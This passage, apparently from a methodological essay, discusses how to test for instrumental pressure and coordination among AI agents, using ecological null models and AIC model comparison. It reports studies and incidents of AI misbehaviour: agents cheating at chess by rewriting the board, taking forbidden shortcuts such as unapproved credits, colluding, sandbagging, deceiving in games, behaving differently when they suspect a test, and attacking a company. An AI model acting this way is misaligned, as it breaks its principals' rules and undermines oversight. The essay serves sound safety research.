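| Practical criterion above the block-shuffled null (p-value) | Below 0.001% | Below 0.001% | 2% |
| Single groups with significant synergy in pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Synergy in pairs after removing naive behaviour, with finer categories (p-value) | 99.9% | 89.6% | 2.5% |
| Three agents jointly predict the group's error (p-value) | 97.4% | 84.6% | Below 0.001% |

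The choice of null changes the conclusion. Under the block shuffle, all three prompts seem to produce coordination. After removing what naive agents would do, only the third prompt does, and the evidence for it is modest (p = 0.025). Riedl also found that more groups had agents with distinct roles under the persona prompt than under the plain one, and more still under the third. The prompts did not differ significantly in how often groups solved the game.

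The third prompt included an instruction to complement the group, so its result is partly a planted positive case. It shows that the tests can detect coordination the experimenter asked for.

The tests are much weaker when applied to a single group. On the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of groups had a p-value below 5%, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. Yet Fisher's method, which combines independent tests, gave a joint p-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for all the groups. Many slightly low p-values can produce such a result. If each of 600 groups had a p-value of 0.3, the joint p-value would be roughly one in a million.

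Small errors in each test can add up in the same way, so the joint result is reliable only if the null is accurate. The share of significant groups reveals little by itself. For the smaller model Llama 3.1 8B, it was 3.3%, almost the same as for GPT-4.1, but the joint p-value was 1. An investigator with one suspicious group would learn very little from this criterion.

### What information decomposition adds

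Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, argue that researchers use "emergence" and "synergy" too loosely for anyone to test or dispute their claims. They propose dividing the information that two sources carry about an outcome into four parts:

I(X₁, X₂; Y) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Suppose an investigator uses the records of two agents to predict whether a data theft succeeds. Information is redundant if either record alone reveals it, and unique if only one does. It is synergistic if the investigator needs both records, as when one agent holds an encrypted file and the other holds the key. On this proposal, a group's behaviour is emergent only if the agents carry synergistic information about an outcome that matters to the task.

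Distinguishing synergy from redundancy makes claims about groups more precise. Two agents that fail on the same hard tasks mostly carry redundant information, so their similarity is no evidence of a division of labour. But synergy is a poor definition of harmful coordination. A thousand copies that flood a server with the same request do harm together, yet their records are almost entirely redundant. Riedl and Rosas note that cloned or perfectly synchronised parts can't produce synergy. A researcher who looked only for synergy would therefore miss the uniform behaviour that makes populations of copies worrying.

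The size of the synergy also depends on how the researcher chooses to measure redundancy. The theory leaves this choice open because data on two sources give only three equations for four unknown parts. Suppose two agents independently approve or refuse an action with equal probability, and the action goes ahead only if both approve. Their decisions together carry 0.81 bits about the outcome, and each alone carries 0.31 bits. A common measure treats the smaller individual amount as redundant, which leaves 0.5 bits of synergy. Another measure that Riedl and Rosas describe counts only what someone could disclose without revealing either agent's decision, and gives 0.31 bits.

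With six or more sources, the full decomposition has too many terms to compute, so researchers usually examine pairs or triplets and can miss patterns among larger groups. Small samples inflate estimates of synergy. The results also depend on what the researcher counts as a part, which outcome they predict and how far ahead they look.

Riedl and Rosas recommend reporting these choices, stating what each null model preserves and destroys, and checking the software on cases with known answers. The test cases include one source that copies another, an outcome that depends on whether two sources differ, and the approval rule above. They also warn that synergy in observed data does not show what caused it. A causal claim needs an experiment that randomises something, such as the prompt. To test for instrumental pressure, the researcher would have to randomise how useful the behaviour is, whichever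 statistic they use to measure the result.

### Contact without a payoff

Tanaka's model predicts how fast a behaviour with no advantage would spread through random copying, but a simpler test can be done without that prediction.

In a hypothetical experiment, a researcher randomly picks two of ten agents and starts them on a particular method. If every agent is equally likely to copy any other, the method should eventually take over in 20% of runs. If it takes over in seven of ten runs, something favours the method, because random copying would produce that result less than once in 1,000 such experiments.

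The researcher then repeats the experiment with payoffs adjusted so that the method's payoff is no higher than its rival's. If the method still takes over in 70% of runs, the payoff is probably not the reason, and a preference for the method's name or wording is more likely. If takeovers fall to about 20%, the higher payoff was helping the method spread. That would be evidence of selection through copying, but not that the method is useful for many goals.

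Harmless choices in the same runs can serve as a second baseline, much as geneticists compare changes that alter a protein with changes in the same gene that don't. If agents also choose between two equally good file formats, the researcher can see how strongly they copy one another when the choice doesn't matter. The researcher then has less freedom to adjust a neutral model until it fits. The baseline is imperfect because agents may readily copy a file format but refuse to copy theft.

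### Making the behaviour useless

Experiments on power-seeking have often measured how frequently models evade control or win by illegitimate means, according to *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), a critique of research on AI scheming. In one report it cites, agents playing chess against a strong program occasionally cheated by altering the board, especially when the researchers had told them they couldn't win by normal play. This suggests that agents are more likely to cheat when they need to, although telling them this could also hint that they should cheat.

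Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, varied usefulness more systematically. They gave ten models seven tasks that a remote office worker might do on a computer. In one, the agent had to keep a cloud service running despite a budget shortfall. It could cut costs and request an extension, or it could take credits from another team without approval. Each task had eight versions, and each model attempted every version three times, which made 210 attempts per version. Five versions matter most here:

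| Version | Shortcut allowed | Shortcut useful | Official route | Attempts with shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | No | Yes | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Critical stakes | No | Yes | Open | 4 of 210 |
| Permitted | Yes | Yes | Open | 17 of 210 |
| Permitted but useless | Yes | No | Open | 1 of 210 |
| Official route blocked | No | Yes | Blocked | 37 of 210 |

The fall from 17 to 1 is good evidence that usefulness affects what these agents do, because permission stayed the same. But taking a permitted shortcut breaks no rule, so the comparison doesn't show that usefulness leads agents to disobey.

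The rise from 4 to 37 does concern forbidden behaviour. Blocking the official route made the shortcut necessary, but it also meant that agents met errors, kept working after failing and had more time to notice the shortcut. In 74 of the 83 cases that a transcript review supported, the agent had tried the official route first. To help separate these causes, a further version could block the official route and include a forbidden shortcut that visibly doesn't help. If agents still took it, frustration or extra exploration would be a better explanation than usefulness.

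Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no coherent strategic planning against users. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86 cases of the behaviour across all versions. All the agents worked alone, so the results show how usefulness affects individual agents but not whether contact between agents strengthens the effect.

Making a behaviour useless can also produce a false negative if agents keep doing it anyway. Cahyono's agents, for example, kept colluding after the reward had stopped. Each agent should therefore start fresh and see only one version of the task, though a habit from training may still remain.

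To check whether agents were just repeating their old verdicts, Cahyono cut off the agents' histories at a point before they first colluded, when they had mostly rejected each other's work, and changed the rule so that they could accept a summary. They accepted in 88 of 90 first verdicts, as fresh agents did, so they were not just repeating themselves.

#### When usefulness and contact combine

Usefulness may matter more in a group than alone. To test this, the researcher needs four conditions. In an invented example, the rates of misbehaviour are:

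| | Behaviour useless | Behaviour useful |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 2% | 10% |
| In a group | 4% | 30% |

Usefulness raises the rate by 8 points among lone agents and by 26 points in groups, which is evidence of instrumental pressure in both settings. How much the group appears to strengthen this pressure depends on the null model. If effects add, usefulness adds 8 points and contact adds 2 to the baseline of 2%, so the expected rate is 12%. The observed rate of 30% is 18 points higher. If effects multiply, usefulness makes the rate five times as high and contact doubles it, so the expected rate is 2% × 5 × 2 = 20%, and the observed rate is 10 points higher.

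The additive null makes sense if contact introduces a separate cause of misbehaviour, such as a few agents that obey any request from a peer. The multiplicative null makes sense if agents in a group simply come across the opportunity twice as often, since they would then take it twice as often whether or not it was useful.

In this case the last rate happens to exceed both nulls. Had it been 16%, it would have been 4 percentage points above the additive null and 4 below the multiplicative one. A researcher who picked the null after seeing the data could then report either that groups amplify instrumental pressure or that they dampen it. The researcher therefore has to choose the null before seeing the data and justify it by how contact is supposed to work.

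### Changing the final goal

An agent may do something more often when it is useful, but only in one kind of task. Omohundro and Bostrom's thesis concerns behaviour that helps with many different goals. To test it, a researcher gives agents the same opportunity but different goals. The opportunity could be extra computing time, for example, which could help one agent analyse medical data, another test software and a third plan deliveries.

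The researcher must first check that the extra time helps with each goal, for instance by openly giving it to some agents and measuring their success. Goals that don't benefit from the extra time would dilute the result, but they are worth including as a separate set, because the behaviour should be rarer there if instrumental pressure is driving it.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* proves that no convergent aim can rank all the options an agent might face. In many situations, neither option gives more power in a sense that matters for most goals, so the instrumental convergence thesis predicts nothing. A fair test needs a choice in which one option clearly leaves the agent able to do more. The paper argues that the thesis is more informative when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power, but small experiments can't safely reproduce those conditions.

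Similar rates across goals would support the thesis, whereas in most null model tests a difference supports the suspected cause. An experiment with too few groups will usually find no significant difference between goals, and the researcher could mistake this for convergence. The researcher should state in advance how large a difference would count against the thesis, and run enough groups to detect a difference that large.

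Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues' seven tasks are not a clean test of this kind, because each had its own goal and shortcut. Three of the tasks produced 73 of the 86 cases. This does not support a uniform tendency, but some shortcuts may have been easier to find than others.

### Checking the test

#### Planted cases

Before applying a test to unexplained behaviour, the researcher should try it on groups where the answer is known. For negative cases, the researcher can combine the records of agents that worked alone into artificial groups, including some with very uneven tasks. The researcher needs about 200 of these groups to distinguish a false positive rate of 10% from the intended 5% with 80% power.

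To create positive cases, the researcher can instruct some agents to coordinate, or reward them for a harmless behaviour and then stop. These cases should vary in strength, because a test that detects ten agents under direct orders may miss two that cooperate loosely. Nakamura and colleagues distinguish collusion that the experimenter specifies from collusion that affects agents' choices. Agents may fail to carry out an instruction to collude, so the researcher should confirm that they colluded before counting a missed case as the test's error.

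Molina and Stone's objection to artificial communities also applies here. Planted cases show how a test performs on the kinds of group the researcher thought to build, and real groups may differ.

The labels that judge models assign also need checking. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, two judge models agreed on 69% of responses on average, but on only 55% at the stage where the measured rate peaked. With that much disagreement, using a different judge could change the measured effect.

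#### Runs, not agents

Agents in the same group influence one another, so they are not independent observations. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.5, then 100 agents in ten groups provide about as much information on the average rate as 18 independent agents. When the researcher assigns conditions to whole groups, the run is the unit of replication, so any shuffling of conditions must keep all the agents in a run together.

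With three runs in each of two conditions, there are only 20 ways to divide the six runs into two groups of three. Even if every run in one condition is worse than every run in the other, the two-sided p-value is 10%. With four runs per condition, the same separation would give a p-value of 2.9%.

The number of tasks imposes a similar limit. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues ran 210 attempts per version on only seven tasks. If a difference between versions came from three tasks, a sign test across tasks could not give a p-value below 25%, however often the agents repeated them. The result would be solid for those tasks but weak evidence about new ones.

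#### Power

The choice of null affects power as well as the size of the excess. In the example with rates of 2%, 10%, 4% and 30%, suppose a researcher wants 80% power to detect that contact strengthens the effect of usefulness. If the null assumes that effects add, the test needs about 90 agents per condition when all agents act independently. It needs about 250, or 25 runs in each group condition, when members of a group of ten have a correlation of 0.3. If the null assumes that effects multiply, the test needs thousands of agents per condition, because the null then depends on the ratio of two small rates, 4% and 2%.

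#### Agents that recognise a test

Agents' recognition that they are being tested distorts a comparison most when it is more common in one condition than in another. Suppose a shortcut's usefulness has no direct effect on whether agents take it, and 10% of agents take it unless they suspect a test, in which case none do. A useless shortcut may look like bait. If half the agents suspect a test when the shortcut is useless and none do when it is useful, 5% will take the useless shortcut and 10% will take the useful one, so usefulness will seem to double the rate of misbehaviour.

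Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of such awareness in 11 of 1,680 transcripts, and in ten of those the agent did not take the shortcut. This is only partly reassuring, because they could detect only suspicions that agents had written down. Researchers can compare recognition rates between conditions, ask separate agents to guess the purpose of each version, and redesign any version whose purpose they can guess.

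## Who bears the burden of proof when errors are costly?

Even a careful test for instrumental pressure will often give an unclear result, and people must still decide what to believe and what to do. One rule is to assume that only chance or a shared situation is responsible until someone shows otherwise. Ecologists argued about this rule for decades. Researchers are now having much the same argument about scheming, an AI system's covert pursuit of goals that its developers or users did not intend.

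### Should chance be the default?

In 1979 Strong, Szyska and Simberloff proposed that ecologists always begin with the hypothesis that a community's characteristics are random. In a passage that Bausman quotes in *Modeling* (2018), they gave this hypothesis "logical primacy" over all others. Until ecologists rejected it, a good match between the data and a theory of competition would not count as evidence for competition.

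The rule drew on the philosopher Karl Popper's view that science advances by trying to refute hypotheses, and on parsimony, the preference for simpler explanations. Gotelli recalls that the philosophical side of the dispute was about whether ecologists should adopt strict versions of both. The rule also responded to a real fault, because ecologists at the time could explain almost any pattern by competition. Simberloff, quoted by Zhang, said in 1983 that he had never denied the importance of competition: "All I've been addressing is the canons of evidence."

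But we can demand better evidence without making chance the default. As Zhang points out, an ecologist can show through fieldwork or an experiment that two birds compete, without running a null model. Rejecting a null model also isn't enough to show that they compete.

A default that looks neutral can also be a substantive claim. According to Bausman, the null modellers sometimes presented their random tables as reshuffled data and sometimes as a causal account in which birds reach islands by chance. Unlike the reshuffling, the causal account is a claim about how birds travel, so it needs evidence of its own. In 1985 the biologist Leigh Van Valen complained in *Nature* that accepting a null hypothesis until someone disproved it had become almost standard in ecology and several related fields.

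Low power also makes the rule unfair. Toft and Shea warned in 1983 that researchers who used null models tended to ignore the risk of missing a real effect. They cited pesticides and drugs, where missing an effect can seriously harm health and the economy.

Suppose an ecologist gives competition a 50% probability and runs a test with 20% power at the 5% threshold. The result will be non-significant 80% of the time if there is competition, and 95% of the time if there isn't. A non-significant result should therefore lower the probability of competition only from 50% to 46%, but under the rule the ecologist would still attribute the pattern to chance.

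### Pseudo-null hypotheses

*Not Null Enough* (Bausman and Halina, 2018) uses the term "pseudo-null" for a hypothesis whose supporters call it the null because it is simple. The label gives the hypothesis an unearned advantage, because researchers must then reject it before they can accept a rival, and must accept it as the best explanation if they can't reject it.

Hubbell wrote in 2006 that a good fit by a neutral model "shifts the burden of proof" to anyone who wants a more complex theory. Bausman and Halina found the same reasoning in research on chimpanzees. Chimpanzees prefer to steal food that a competitor can't see, and most researchers conclude that they keep track of what others see. The psychologist Daniel Povinelli and colleagues argue instead that chimpanzees follow rules about behaviour, for example that another animal will defend food in its line of gaze. They call this the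 null hypothesis, and hold that until somebody falsifies it, there is no evidence of mindreading in animals.

In a well-run experiment, the special treatment of the null hypothesis is justified. Suppose researchers test whether a drug improves memory by giving it to a random half of their volunteers. Age and education also affect memory, and the researchers can measure how much from the variation within each group. The null hypothesis is that this variation is enough to explain the difference between the groups. If the researchers fail to reject it, they have found no clear effect of the drug. They already knew that age and education affect memory, so they don't need the test to establish that.

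Physicists searching for the Higgs boson similarly compared their data with known background processes. If the background had explained the data, they would have reported a lack of evidence for the boson, not a discovery about the background.

Neutral theory and Povinelli's rules have no such standing, because researchers dispute whether they explain the case at hand. Povinelli's hypothesis is also hard to refute. Bausman and Halina observe that its supporters typically wait for a result and then propose a rule that would have produced it.

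Simplicity doesn't justify the advantage either. Bausman and Halina count three adjustable parameters in neutral theory, which leaves out selection, and two in the older broken-stick model, which includes it. A theory can therefore involve fewer causes and still have more freedom to fit the data. Purves and Pacala's niche model has the same mathematics as a neutral model, so the two differ only in how ecologists interpret them.

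A starting assumption can be legitimate when there is separate evidence for it. In *Modeling*, Bausman gives the example of physicists who take inertia as a baseline and attribute a planet's departures from straight-line motion to gravity. Ecologists could use drift the same way, but they would first need to show that it is a suitable baseline for the community they are studying, and calling the model neutral does not show this.

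Zhang agrees that neutral theory is a pseudo-null but criticises Bausman and Halina's proposed replacement, a null hypothesis in which individuals of different species are scattered at random in space and time. A test of that null could neither establish selection nor rule it out. Zhang also objects that such a test compares many simulated communities with only one real community. This objection is weaker, because an ordinary experiment also produces a single test statistic to compare with a null distribution.

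Zhang leaves null models a more modest role, illustrated by the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. Residents on a grid move only if too few of their neighbours, say under a third, belong to their own group, yet the grid still becomes strongly segregated. This shows that segregation alone is not proof of extreme racism, though it doesn't show that real cities are free of racism. In the same way, a null model can challenge the inference that a pattern was caused by competition.

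A solo baseline for AI agents works like the null hypothesis in the memory experiment, because researchers measure it. The explanation that the agents "were only copying one another" is a pseudo-null unless somebody has measured how readily they copy.

### Controls for research on AI scheming

*Lessons from a Chimp*, by Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, compares research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The ape researchers reported remarkable feats, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" when she first saw a swan. But they did not work out how often apes would produce such combinations by chance.

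The psychologist Herb Terrace then documented every interaction between a chimpanzee named Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers were unconsciously prompting the right signs. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" was a repeated plea for an orange. The earlier studies had not ruled out the more mundane hypothesis that apes signed more or less at random until they got a treat.

Summerfield and colleagues find similar gaps in research on AI. In one widely cited story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker through TaskRabbit, a site for odd jobs, and lied to get help with a test designed to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and operated the browser. In studies of "sandbagging", or deliberate underperformance, researchers trained or instructed models to give wrong answers, so the results are consistent with the null hypothesis that models follow instructions. A study of cheating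 at chess counted unexpected moves as possible attempts to confuse the opponent, although they might have been bad moves. But Summerfield and colleagues accept that the model o3 often cheated, because it tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

They also argue that perfect behaviour is a poor null hypothesis, because models make random errors. A better comparison would keep the structure of a scenario but remove the threatening content. Suppose researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and then to shut itself down, and it sometimes carries on. For comparison, they could tell it to recommend one dessert and then tell it that another is better. If the model is equally inconsistent in both cases, its behaviour may have nothing to do with avoiding shutdown.

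A comparison like this measures the rival explanation, so it doesn't rely on a pseudo-null. Summerfield and colleagues come closer to relying on one when they cite the principle that we shouldn't attribute behaviour to complex mental processes if a simpler explanation is available. Povinelli's side used much the same argument about chimpanzees. But "the model was only following instructions" is also a causal claim, and it needs testing just as "the model was scheming" does.

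Later research answers parts of the critique. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (2025) separates what agents can do when told to scheme from what they do without such prompting. In one game, every model chose deception over confession every time without being told to, which counts against the idea that models deceive only on request. But few ordinary tasks offer a choice between deceiving and confessing, so this rate is weak evidence of how often models deceive in everyday work.

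In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) looked for real cases of scheming in response to the complaint that experiments are contrived. They analysed more than 183,000 transcripts that people posted on the social network X and identified 698 incidents between October 2025 and March 2026. Some involved only misaligned or only covert behaviour, which they call "scheming-related". The monthly number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, while posts discussing scheming rose 1.7-fold.

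The comparison with posts suggests that growing interest in the subject explains only part of the rise, but it doesn't control for any increase in how much people used AI agents. The 698 cases can't be used to calculate a rate, because the search looked for posts about scheming and nobody knows how many conversations went unposted. The cases are good evidence that such behaviour occurs outside experiments, but weak evidence about its cause.

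In July 2026, agents attacked a real company, Hugging Face, without human direction, which made it much harder for critics to dismiss harmful behaviour by agents as a product of fictional scenarios. Controls have also improved. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found that agents almost stopped taking a permitted shortcut once it was made useless. This is the kind of comparison Summerfield and colleagues wanted. Critics can still object when researchers infer a motive from the behaviour alone.

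### Acting before the cause is known

Summerfield and colleagues anticipate the objection that, because scheming could be catastrophic, researchers should count any sign of it as evidence. They reply that letting the stakes influence the assessment of evidence encourages groupthink, and that work without credibility harms the whole field. This is a good answer to the question of what to believe, but the stakes should still influence decisions about how to act.

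The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson, who developed much of the theory of hypothesis testing, made a similar point in 1933. In a passage that Bausman and Halina quote, they compared choosing between errors to a court deciding whether it is worse to convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one. The answer depends partly on whether the punishment is death or a fine.

A simple rule follows from this. Let p be the probability that a danger is real. Taking a precaution against a danger that doesn't exist costs 1, and failing to act against a real one costs c. On average, acting costs 1 − p and not acting costs pc. Acting is therefore cheaper when

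p > 1 / (1 + c)

If the two errors are equally harmful, the threshold for taking precautions is 50%. If a miss does 20 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is about 5%. At that probability, about 19 precautions in 20 will turn out to have been unnecessary, but together those 19 do slightly less harm than a single miss. These thresholds assume that precautions always work. If a precaution prevents only half the harm, the 5% threshold roughly doubles.

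A non-significant test often leaves the probability above the threshold. The table shows how far such a result should lower it, for tests at the 5% significance level:

| Probability before the test | After, with 50% power | After, with 80% power | After, with 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.5% | 2.3% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 18.4% | 8.3% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 34.5% | 17.4% | 5.0% |

With c = 20, six of these nine results would still justify a precaution. A significant result can also justify one even when the danger remains unlikely. If the danger had a 1% probability before a test with 80% power, a significant result raises that probability to about 14%, which is well above the threshold for a precaution.

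This rule uses the probability of harm, and agents can do harm without instrumental pressure, as when copies of one model flood a server out of habit. So a test that finds no instrumental pressure is no reason to treat the agents as safe.

A precaution can stop a behavior without revealing its cause. If a developer cuts off contact between agents and their attacks stop, the agents might have been conforming, obeying one another or pooling resources they needed. The developer would still need to know the cause to find a lasting remedy.

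Under this rule, much of the argument is about the values of p and c. Someone who sets c at 1,000 will act at a probability of 0.1% and could justify almost any restriction. Nobody can estimate such a small probability reliably. False alarms also make people less likely to believe the next warning. Anyone who proposes a precaution should therefore state both numbers, so that others can challenge them.

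### Comparing several explanations

The choice of default matters less when researchers compare several explanations on equal terms. Gotelli and McGill suggested comparing the neutral model's fit with that of other models of ecological processes, although they warned that this may require more data than ecologists often have. One common measure is the Akaike information criterion:

AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

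Here k is the number of adjustable parameters, and L is the probability of the data under the best-fitting version of the model. A lower score is better, so an extra parameter is worth adding only if it improves the fit enough to lower the score.

In an invented experiment, 400 agents have the opportunity to take a forbidden shortcut. The numbers that take it are:

| | Shortcut useless | Shortcut useful |
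|---|---|---|
| Alone | 10 of 100 | 12 of 100 |
| In a group | 30 of 100 | 33 of 100 |

If we treat the agents as independent for simplicity, the scores are:

| Model | Parameters | AIC |
|---|---|---|
| One rate for all agents | 1 | 415.8 |
| Rate depends on usefulness | 2 | 417.4 |
| Rate depends on contact | 2 | 391.8 |
| Separate rate for each condition | 4 | 395.4 |

The model based on contact is clearly better supported, but the effect sizes are more informative than the ranking. Contact raises the rate by 20.5 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval (a range of values reasonably compatible with the data) from about 13 to 28 points. Usefulness raises it by 2.5 points, with an interval from about −5 to +10. The effect of usefulness is not statistically significant, but anyone deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know that the data are still compatible with a rise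 of 10 points.

Model comparison can mislead when the true explanation is not among the models compared. Bausman and Halina warn that the winner may only be the best of several bad models. Suppose the researcher had not thought of contact and had compared only the first two models. The single rate would have won, although it predicts about 21 offenders in every condition and the real numbers range from 10 to 33. The AIC would not reveal this poor fit, because it only ranks the models against each other. A standard null hypothesis test of the winning model would, because a single rate would produce numbers this uneven only about once in 80,000 experiments.

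A model can pass that check and still be misinterpreted. Agents in groups might take the shortcut more often because they share a crowded server that slows the honest route, rather than because they influence one another. A model of crowding would then have the same formula and AIC as the model of contact. More data from the same experiment could not separate the two explanations, but giving the lone agents an equally slow server could.
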